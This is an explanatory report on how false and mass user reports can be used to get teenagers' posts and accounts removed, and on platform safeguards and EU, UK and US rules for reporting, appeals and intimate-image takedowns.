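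TikTok said that people review reported posts and that mass reporting leads neither to automatic removal nor to "a greater likelihood of removal". The programmers disagreed among themselves. The 14-year-old said his script could remove only videos that broke the rules, but could speed up a process that might otherwise take days. A 22-year-old thought the worst an innocent user could face was a block on posting, which TikTok would lift within minutes. A 20-year-old said his tool had also worked against acceptable videos until TikTok fixed a bug, but he normally sold the tool for $50 and so had a reason to exaggerate.

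Two academics the newspaper consulted thought such programs might work, or might have worked when new. Both expected the programs to need a lot of upkeep or manual effort because TikTok would be trying to block them.

Allen Polyakov, a 27-year-old gaming creator, told the newspaper that TikTok had removed videos of him playing Fortnite for supposed nudity or sexual activity. People then came into his livestreams to boast that they had got his videos taken down. Their boasts are better evidence of false reporting than a creator's suspicion, but trolls may also take credit for a mistake by TikTok's own software. Polyakov won most of his appeals, but by then the videos had been down for 48 to 72 hours and the trend they belonged to had often passed.

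Mass reporting could hurt people even if TikTok's statement is true. Moderators who ignore the number of reports will make more mistakes if they have more posts to check. Even a reporting script that only speeds up the removal of real violations lets its user choose who gets punished. If everyone in a class swears in comments but somebody runs the script against one girl, she alone is likely to lose her comments quickly.

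The evidence that a large number of reports could trigger a suspension is stronger for Instagram. For *The Insta-mafia* (2021), Kayser-Bril and colleagues at the research organisation AlgorithmWatch monitored a Telegram group of a few dozen teenagers, apparently mostly in Iraq and Saudi Arabia, who competed to get people thrown off Instagram. With a simple script and several accounts, one member could report a user hundreds of times. Members usually alleged spam, impersonation or self-harm, and according to the article, Facebook, which owned Instagram, suspended the target after several such reports. A 16-year-old member said he then persuaded Facebook that the account was his and sold it for $20 to $50.

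One target was a Dutch teenager, called Emma in the article, who had more than 20,000 followers. People had reported her five or six times in two years, once for impersonation even though she posted plenty of selfies, and she had always recovered her account. The journalists saw her username in the Telegram group and contacted her. Two days after they spoke, her account was gone, and two months later it was still unavailable. The timing makes the group the most likely cause, but only Facebook's records could show how many reports the company had received and whether they caused the suspension. Facebook declined to answer detailed questions on the record, but said it did not allow abuse of its reporting tools and had invested in technology to detect coordinated or automated reports.

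Emma's attackers lived thousands of kilometres away and seem to have wanted money and status. But a classmate with a grudge could have used the same scripts, which needed no special skill and usually ran on a phone.

Both investigations are five years old, and the platforms may have blocked these particular tools, but false complaints can still get Instagram accounts suspended. In September 2026, *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment* (Bradbury, 2026) described criminals who file fraudulent copyright complaints and offer to withdraw them for money. The article isn't about teenagers, and a copyright complaint is a legal claim rather than an ordinary user report.

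### Why a high count can mislead

If twelve people report a post, how they came to report it determines whether it is reasonable to conclude that something is wrong with it.

Suppose that 5% of the posts a platform checks break a rule, so the odds of a violation are 1 to 19 before anyone reports the post. Suppose also that a viewer is three times as likely to report a violation as an acceptable post. Each independent report then triples the odds. (All these numbers are invented.)

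| Independent reports | Odds of a violation | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| 2 | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| 4 | 81 to 19 | 81% |
| 12 | 531,441 to 19 | 99.996% |

Suppose the twelve people are classmates who agreed in a group chat to report the post. Their reports have a single cause, so the platform should count them as one, and the chance of a violation is only 14%. If the group would have reported the girl no matter what she posted, the reports are no evidence about the post, and the chance stays at 5%.

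Several players can also report the same person for the same reason without planning it. *Flag and flaggability in automated moderation* (Kou and Gui, 2021) found that League of Legends players distrusted the reporting tool but also used it for their own purposes. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of why people report content, cites that paper as finding that players report teammates who play badly. If four players blame the fifth for a defeat, all four may report him without discussing it, and none of those reports is evidence that he insulted anyone.

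The Tribunal was less exposed to this problem. It did not hear complaints about unskilled play, although an angry player could have picked a different reason from the menu. Its cases were also based on reports from dozens of matches, according to *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (2014). Many of those reports probably came from players who did not know one another, which makes them better evidence than the same number from students at one school.

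Report counts can also mislead because they depend on the size of the audience. If one viewer in 1,000 reports a harmless video because they dislike it, 100,000 views will produce about 100 reports. A cruel message in a chat with 30 members might produce three. A platform that sorted its queue by number of reports would review the harmless video first.

Platforms can look for signs that reports have a common source, but these signs are not always clear. In *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing*, Laufer and Grupen (2022) analysed 5,164 call records from a US hotline on crimes by immigrants, which pranksters had flooded with spam. They used a language model to compare the meaning of the reports. The spam covered many subjects, but reports on the same subject were fairly similar, which they took as a sign of coordination. This is weak evidence, because by their measures the spam reports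 resembled one another slightly less than the real ones did. Much of the spam, such as reports of UFOs, was also easy to spot. Comparing wording is impossible when a false report consists only of a tap on "impersonation".

User reports can still be useful. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that reported content on the question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers was very likely to break the rules, even though users could send unlimited reports and faced no penalty for false ones. One report there would have raised the odds of a violation far more than threefold. But most Yahoo Answers users had no history with each other, whereas classmates in a feud have a reason to lie.

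A rejected report can also be honest, because even severe bullying can look harmless to an outsider, as the review that Fairplay cited showed. For example, a bully might post "Happy Tuesday" to mock a boy who cried on a Tuesday. If the boy reports that post as bullying and the bully does the same to the boy's holiday photo, a moderator sees two complaints about seemingly harmless posts and can't tell which is honest without knowing what happened that Tuesday.

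### When the target loses the account

False or selective reports could make other bullying worse. Suppose a classmate taunts a boy by sending him "Happy Tuesday" every day, and after three weeks he answers, "Shut up, you idiot." The classmate reports the answer, the platform suspends the boy's account, and he can no longer open the messages that would prove what happened. Researchers have documented some parts of this sequence better than others.

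A coded insult can get past the filter because a private code word gives a classifier little to score. The evidence for this is strong, and there is also some evidence that platforms penalise targets for answering back. *There is literally zero funding* (2026), a paper about organisations whose reports get priority under EU law, cites a study of blind TikTok users. The study's title quotes a participant who "got flagged for supposed bullying" after responding to someone who had harassed them about their disability. This is unsurprising, since Twitch's AutoMod reacted mainly to particular words and the Ask.fm training data labelled victims' self-defence as bullying. But none of these sources shows how often targets are penalised for responding.

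The problem could be worse when moderators see only a few messages. According to Wang and colleagues' 2023 study of reporting on encrypted services, WhatsApp forwards the last five messages of the conversation when a user reports an account, and Facebook Messenger forwards 30. If the boy's outburst took five short messages, a WhatsApp moderator would see it but none of the taunts.

The report in this example is true, because the boy did call someone an idiot. A bully who can provoke the target into breaking a rule doesn't need to lie, and a system that looks only for false reports would miss this case.

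The same account can be reported as both a target of harassment and a harasser. In November 2014, the advocacy group Women, Action, and the Media spent three weeks collecting reports of harassment on Twitter and passing the serious ones to the company. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (Matias, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) found that 27 of the 179 accounts reported as targets, or 15%, were named as harassers in other reports. The researchers suggest that some of these users may have harassed others, while harassers may have falsely reported others to silence them. The data do not show how many accounts fit each explanation.

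The link between a penalised reply and a lost account is mostly inferred, because Kayser-Bril's investigation shows suspensions after false reports, not after a target's angry reply. A single "idiot" would more plausibly lead to a warning. The risk of suspension grows if the bully repeatedly provokes the boy and reports each reply, because the violations can add up.

Matias and colleagues warn that suspending an account, including the harasser's, can make it harder to report harassment to the police. A target whose own account is suspended would presumably lose access to the messages in it, and perhaps the ability to report the bully from inside the app. Screenshots saved elsewhere would survive, but Twitter at the time did not accept screenshots as evidence.

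A quick appeal may not restore everything a target loses to false reports. In *The weaponization of platform governance*, Meisner (2023) interviewed creators who had been mass reported and found that it left them with few places to turn and restricted their access to the platform's own support. Emma once had to switch to a business account to reach anyone at Facebook, which many teenagers would not know to do.

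Users still complain about appeals at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2026) said in March that people would continue to play a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. But in July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) described users whose appeals seemed to reach only software, and a petition for human review with more than 60,000 signatures. One woman who ran an English-teaching business lost her appeal after a week. Meta told her, "All your information will be permanently deleted," and allowed no further review. Meta said that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and that older tools had banned the five accounts in the original New York Times report. These bans were blamed on Meta's own systems, not on false reports, but a teenager falsely reported by classmates would depend on the same appeals process.

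None of these sources documents the whole sequence happening to one teenager. Each step is plausible, and some have happened to real people, but the full sequence is still an inference.

These sources also don't measure how many teenagers have lost a post or an account because of false reports. Kayser-Bril thought mass reporting probably affected thousands of Europeans but was less common than insults. In AlgorithmWatch's survey of 75 British Facebook users, 21 said the platform had blocked or suspended them. The sample was not representative, and the figure covers blocks and suspensions for any reason, including deserved ones.

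The Twitter project's figures do not give a rate of false reports either. Its reviewers judged 317 of 811 incoming reports to be genuine, but the other 494 were not all lies, partly because the group declined to pursue some reports that showed no sign of gendered harassment. Twenty survey respondents in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) raised the need to prevent malicious reporting. A platform could estimate the rate much better by counting the penalties that followed reports against teenagers' accounts and having trained staff recheck a random sample of those cases, including the surrounding conversation.

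### Meta's reliance on reports since 2025

A platform that relies more on users to report bullying gives those users more influence over whom it punishes. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would focus on illegal and severe violations. For less severe ones, Meta would "rely on someone reporting an issue before we take action", as quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*. Meta would also require more confidence before its filters removed anything. Zuckerberg called this a trade-off in which Meta would catch less bad content but wrongly remove fewer posts.

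For bullying, the change was one of degree. Meta had already said in *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) that its figures reflected "having to rely on reports from our community", because the same word can be a joke between friends and an attack from someone else.

The policy still seems to be in force. In its March 2026 announcement, Meta said its proactive enforcement was aimed at illegal and very severe content, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. It did not list bullying among its examples. The company plans to introduce more advanced AI over the next few years and says the AI can adapt to code words, slang and the changing meanings of emoji. That could eventually help with disguised insults, but Meta's published early results concern scams, impersonation, sexual solicitation and stolen accounts.

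Meta may now be finding less bullying by itself. Social Media Today reported a 20% fall over three quarters in the company's proactive detection of bullying and harassment. This measure compares what Meta finds with what users report, so it can fall because the software finds less or because users report more. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. That finding fits the trade-off Zuckerberg described, but it concerns hate speech and does not show how bullying among teenagers has changed.

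Meta still makes a considerable number of mistakes. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average enforcement precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about one in twelve enforcement actions on Instagram was wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a much smaller figure for wrongful removals as a share of all content users produced, less than 0.1% in a quarter of 2025.

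These figures can both be correct because they divide the mistakes by different totals. If users publish a million posts and Meta removes 10,000, including 800 by mistake, its precision is 92% and it has wrongly removed 0.08% of all posts. In this example, a teenager whose post has just been removed faces an 8% chance that the removal was a mistake. The overall averages do not separate removals that followed a user report from those that Meta's software started.

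Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, has agreed for the first time to examine how Meta disables accounts. Meta has also made commitments to the European Commission to simplify reporting and appeals for EU users.

Meta's 2025 change probably protects some teenagers from mistakes by filters, including victims who repeat an insult when they ask for help. It may also favour groups. Suppose ten pupils and the boy they are bullying all write rude comments. A filter that checks everything would apply the same threshold to all eleven. If Meta waits for reports, the boy receives ten complaints when each pupil reports him once, while he has to report ten people to get the same attention for their comments. He may also decide that reporting them isn't worth the risk of retaliation.

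## How can reporting be protected from abuse without deterring victims?

Making reports harder to send could prevent many false ones, but many young people already don't report abuse. Internet Matters' *Understanding & improving how children report online harm* (2025) describes a nationally representative UK survey of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17. Of these, 71% had experienced harm online, and only 36% of those had reported it to the platform. Children who had been bullied online were less likely to have reported it if they knew the bullies (31%) than if the bullies were strangers (55%). In a focus group, a 15-year-old girl said people might be scared that the other person would find out, "Like if it's someone from your school".

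US children gave similar answers in Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). Thorn, a charity that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,003 children aged 9 to 17 in November and December 2025. It asked what would make them more likely to report a user who had made them feel uncomfortable or unsafe.

| Condition | Share more likely to report |
|---|---|
| The report is anonymous | 79% |
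| A person who works for the platform reviews it | 71% |
| They know the user only online | 67% |
| An independent organisation reviews it | 55% |
| They know the user offline | 40% |
| An AI program reviews it | 39% |
| There is a "possibility of being kicked off" the platform | 31% |
| The user would know who had reported them | 29% |

These are predictions, and a child who didn't choose "more likely" may not care about that condition. Thorn also asked what children had done after an online sexual interaction, such as receiving a sexual message. Three quarters had blocked the other person, but only 53% had reported them. These figures don't cover bullying, but one 14-year-old boy's explanation would apply to it. He said that blocking people stops them contacting you, whereas if you report them, you're a snitch.

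In the UK survey, 28% of the children who had made a report said the platform never told them what happened. Most of them (66%) were happy with the outcome, but about four in ten of all the children surveyed thought platforms didn't respond or took too long.

In the survey, however, at least 5% of the children who had reported something said they did it because they disliked the user and wanted to get them in trouble. Their reports may still have been true, but any safeguard has to account for children using the same button to get help and to punish people they dislike.

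### Merging and limiting reports

A platform can weaken mass reporting by treating reports from a common source as one. If twelve classmates agree to report a girl, for example, the platform could check whether the reports against her account arrived within an hour from users who follow one another or share a device. It could then group those reports into a single case with the priority of one report.

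However, honest reports can also start with one person's request. *Cleaning Up the Streets* is based on interviews with 25 people who had reported at least one social media post in the previous month. Several had reported a post because somebody asked them to. One participant's friend told a group chat that a post was bothering her and wrote, "Can you all please report and join me?" The participants said they still decided for themselves whether the post deserved to be reported. Most relied on their own sense of right and wrong, and few consulted the platform's rules. They hoped that if everyone reported harmful posts, the site would be better for all.

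They were most frustrated that platforms seemed to do nothing. One man even "liked" offensive posts to help them spread, because he thought more people would then report them and the platform would act sooner. If a single report gets no response, honest users have a reason to organise, and their reports then look much like an attack. A platform that answered single reports reliably would make it easier to tell honest reports from an attack.

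The participants were 20 to 53 years old, and the researchers deliberately chose many from marginalised groups. None admitted to misusing reports, but some knew people who had lost accounts because of false reports. The interviews are therefore better evidence about honest reporting by adults than about feuds between teenagers.

Merging reports is safest if it changes only the weight given to their number. Moderators should still be able to read what each person wrote, because a later reporter may be the one who explains the hidden insult. Determined attackers can avoid having their reports merged by spacing them out or using accounts with no visible connection.

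Rate limits work better against scripts than against groups. With a limit of five reports a day, one account can't send hundreds, but twelve classmates can still send 60. The limit would also prevent a boy insulted by ten pupils from reporting more than five of them that day. The platform could let him list all ten in one report. It could also start with a generous limit and tighten it only for users who have sent several obviously false reports.

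### Weighting reports by track record

Another approach is to give more weight to people whose earlier reports were sound. A simple rule is

weight = (upheld reports + 1) / (total reports + 2)

The added numbers work as if everyone started with one imaginary upheld report and one imaginary rejected report. A newcomer's weight is therefore 0.5, and a single decision can't move anyone's weight to 0 or 1.

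| Reporter's record | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Eight of ten reports upheld | 9 / 12 | 0.75 |
| No reports yet | 1 / 2 | 0.5 |
| None of six reports upheld | 1 / 8 | 0.125 |

The rule works well against someone who repeatedly sends false reports, but it can also penalize a victim whose true reports are rejected. Suppose the boy whose classmate taunts him with "Happy Tuesday" has reported those messages six times. All six reports were true, but the moderators saw a friendly greeting and rejected them, so his weight is now 0.125. If the classmate threatens to beat him up, the boy's report of the threat will count a quarter as much as another user's first report.

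The classmate could have a weight of 0.75 if moderators had upheld eight of his ten reports about openly rude messages from other people. His reports would count six times as much as those of the boy he bullies. Moderators would have to uphold the boy's next six reports just to bring his weight back to 0.5.

His weight could fall further even if nobody makes another mistake. If the platform never reads low-weight reports and eventually closes them as rejected, his seventh report lowers his weight to 1/9 and his eighth to 1/10. A person who sends false reports can escape a bad record by opening a new account, which starts at 0.5, but the boy may not want to give up the account where he talks to his friends.

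The rule's main flaw is that it measures how often moderators agreed with a reporter rather than how often the reporter told the truth. In Mehta and Giunchiglia's study, moderators recognised only 38% of the harmful uses of youth slang. If moderators upheld the same share of a victim's reports of coded insults, the victim's weight would eventually settle near 0.38, below a newcomer's, even if every report was true.

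An operator could count a rejection against the reporter only when the report was clearly false, such as an impersonation complaint about a girl who shows her own face in every video. A finding of "no violation found" would leave the reporter's weight unchanged, so the boy would stay at 0.5. A bully who reported the boy's holiday photo as bullying would also stay at 0.5, because a moderator could not be sure what the photo meant. That seems acceptable if the weight affects only the order in which moderators read less urgent reports. Reports of threats should reach a moderator regardless of the reporter's record.

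### Showing moderators what happened

Moderators would wrongly reject fewer reports if they could see more of the conversation, but attaching only the latest messages may not be enough. If two classmates exchange 40 messages a day, the 30 that Facebook Messenger attaches cover less than a day and include at most one of the daily "Happy Tuesday" taunts. The boy receiving them needs to be able to select examples from several different weeks. The platform should then automatically add the messages around each one, because otherwise a bully could report the boy's angry reply and leave out the provocation.

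The added messages may expose the boy's secrets or things other people told him, and he may decide not to report if strangers will read them. A preview of the report would at least let him see what he would be sharing before he decides. Even a complete record won't show what happened in school on the original Tuesday.

A text box would let him explain. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* tested this and other features in an experiment with 2,936 people in the United States. Each person reported inappropriate posts using one of 54 simulated reporting tools. The tools differed in their categories, whether they showed the platform's rules, whether they had a text box, and what they revealed about who would review the report. Participants then rated the process for consistency, transparency and "voice", meaning how well they could express their objections.

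In one experiment, showing the rules made the reporting process seem more transparent, and a text box gave people a stronger sense of voice. The experiment measured how fair reporting seemed, not whether either feature improved decisions or reduced false reports. But people who think a process is fair may be more willing to use it again.

A text box for explaining a report should be optional, though. In the UK survey, 35% of children said reporting already involved too many steps, and 31% didn't understand the categories. A bully can also write a convincing explanation, so moderators would have to check it against the messages.

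The fairness study also recommends letting people highlight the offending part of a post and follow the progress of their report. Participants in *Cleaning Up the Streets* also wanted progress updates, like those for a parcel. These would help the many children who never hear what happened to their reports, but would do little for people who send false ones.

### Suspensions, appeals and penalties

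A person should review any suspension that the software recommends because of reports before it takes effect. A reviewer who looks at a girl's dog videos can quickly see that she isn't impersonating anyone. Children also seem to prefer human review. In Thorn's survey, 71% said it would make them more likely to report, while only 39% said the same of AI.

Human review takes a lot of labor, however. Reviewing 10,000 such suspensions a day at five minutes each would take about 833 hours, or 104 eight-hour shifts. The safeguard also helps people who are falsely accused more than victims of coded abuse, and it delays action against accounts that really are dangerous. During the review, the platform could stop the reported user from contacting the person who reported them. That would protect a real victim and do little harm to someone falsely accused by a bully.

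Some mistakes will remain, so people need a way to appeal. Platforms usually offer appeals to users they have penalised, but according to the fairness study, people who send reports have few or no ways to challenge a decision. In the UK survey, 37% of children said they would want an explanation if they were unhappy with the result of a report, 32% another review by the platform and 18% a conversation with someone who worked there.

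A successful appeal should correct all the consequences of the mistake. If the girl wins, the violation should disappear from her record. If the boy shows that two of his six rejected reports were right, his weight under the simple rule should rise from 0.125 to 0.375. A suspended user should also be able to read and export old messages during the appeal, because they may contain the evidence.

Appeals can't give back lost time, and bullies can appeal too, which adds to the queue.

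Penalties for false reports might deter some attackers, but they could also frighten victims. In Thorn's survey, 31% said a "possibility of being kicked off" would make them more likely to report, one of the lowest figures in the table. It is unclear from the question who would be kicked off, but if children thought it meant them, the low figure suggests that even an unlikely penalty could deter some of them from reporting.

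Penalties for false reports can also fall on the wrong person. Van der Sar's *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* describes a lawsuit in which a seller of dog photo books accuses a rival of hiring someone to get the seller's accounts banned. According to the complaint, this person sent Meta copyright notices in the seller's name. These are only allegations, and the case isn't about teenagers, but a platform that automatically punished the named sender of a false report could be tricked in the same way into punishing the person being impersonated.

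Platforms should penalize reporters only when there is strong evidence of bad faith, such as a reporting script or repeated false claims after a warning. A rejected report alone shouldn't lead to a penalty. A first penalty could be a temporary limit on reporting that still lets the user report threats and other emergencies.

### EU rules on complaints and unfounded notices

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires several of these safeguards. It has applied to online platforms in general since 17 February 2024, although small companies are exempt from most of the rules described here.

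Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, if it restricts their posts or accounts or rejects their notices. The platform can't fully automate its decisions on these complaints, and qualified staff must supervise them. Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

The Act uses "notice" to mean a report of illegal content, so people who send reports have the clearest rights when they report something illegal. Calling a classmate an idiot may break a platform's rules without breaking the law, so a bullied teenager may have a weaker right to challenge the rejection of a report than the bully has to challenge a suspension.

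Under Article 23, if someone frequently sends "manifestly unfounded" notices or complaints, the platform must warn them and then stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period. It must consider how many were unfounded, what share of the total they made up, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. This is more careful than the simple weighting rule, which considers only the share.

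The Act might still fail the boy. Under its introductory text, a notice is manifestly unfounded if a layperson can see that it is unfounded without any real analysis. Six complaints about "Happy Tuesday" could easily look that way to someone who doesn't know the story. The platform must consider intent and give a warning, which offers him some protection if he gets a chance to explain before it stops reading his reports.

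Under Article 28, platforms that minors can use must take appropriate and proportionate measures to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. The article doesn't specify a reporting tool. Article 14 requires services mainly aimed at or used by minors to explain their rules in a way minors can understand.

### The UK's Online Safety Act

In the United Kingdom, platforms have had a legal duty to protect children from harmful content since 25 July 2025 (Revealing Reality, 2025). The Online Safety Act's child safety duties cover bullying, which the Act defines to include content that is part of a campaign of mistreatment against someone. That definition fits a daily "Happy Tuesday" much better than a rule about offensive words does.

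The Act also requires services to provide ways to report harmful content and to complain. Internet Matters summarises what the regulator Ofcom's codes say about this:

- Anyone in the UK can complain, including a parent or teacher without an account.
- The process must be easy to find and understandable to children, with no more steps than are reasonably necessary.
- Before sending a complaint, people must be able to see what information the service will share.
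- The service must acknowledge complaints and say roughly how long a decision will take.

A company may meet its duties differently if it can show that its method works. These measures address several of the reasons children gave for not reporting, but they don't guarantee anonymity. They also don't require platforms to deal with children's reports first, which Internet Matters recommends. Letting a teacher report on a pupil's behalf could be particularly useful for coded abuse, because the teacher may know what happened and is less likely to fear retaliation.

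### The US 48-hour rule

The United States has a much stricter deadline, but only for intimate images. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires platforms to remove an intimate image published without the pictured person's consent within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The removal rules took effect on 19 May 2026, and the FTC (2026) is now enforcing them. The rules don't cover insults such as "ur an idiot", or ordinary photos posted to humiliate a classmate.

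The rules may help with a newer kind of bullying. In Thorn's survey, 4% of 13- to 17-year-olds said someone had used technology to make a fake nude image of them. The Congressional Research Service warned in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) that a court might read the removal rules as covering only real images, because that part of the law doesn't mention "digital forgeries" separately. But the FTC tells businesses in its guidance that the rules cover fake images and apply to games and messaging services as well as social media.

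A valid request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement that the person believes in good faith that the image was published without consent. A representative, such as a parent, can send it. The FTC also tells platforms to number every request and tell the sender whether they removed the image and, if not, why. This is close to the tracking that participants in *Cleaning Up the Streets* wanted.

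Critics worry about false requests. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the removal system threatens free expression and due process. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, some organisations that have long campaigned for victims of intimate image abuse also had serious reservations about the law. The Congressional Research Service reports the objection that the Act gives people no way to challenge a platform's removal of their lawful images.

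The Act also gives platforms a strong reason to remove images when in doubt. Failing to act on a valid request can lead to a civil penalty of $53,088, but a platform is protected from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith because its publication appeared unlawful. Even with a 1% chance of a penalty, ignoring a doubtful request would have an expected cost of about $531. Investigating the request properly might cost less than that, but removing the image would cost even less.

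The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) answers part of this criticism by suggesting that Congress may have deliberately left out a procedure for contesting removals, to spare victims further harm. If the person who posted an image could formally dispute a removal request, the victim might have to argue with them while worrying that the image would return. Requests must also meet conditions, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 119-82*, on the companion bill, stresses that the 48-hour duty begins only with a valid request from an identifiable person.

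This answer is convincing about the danger to victims but less so about false requests. A signature doesn't prove that the sender is the person in the picture, and The Regulatory Review points out that the Act creates no liability for demonstrably fraudulent notices. A platform could offer its own appeal and keep the image hidden until staff had reviewed it, without telling the poster who had complained. That would protect victims from a confrontation and give others a way to correct a mistake.

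For teenagers, the risk of false requests is probably smaller than with ordinary reports, because a moderator can see at once that a video of a dog isn't an intimate image. The risk would grow if platforms removed everything automatically to meet the deadline. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* calls on companies to include these removals in their transparency reports, so the public can see whether the warnings of abuse were right. The most useful figures would be the number of requests, the share platforms rejected as invalid, and the number of removals they later reversed.
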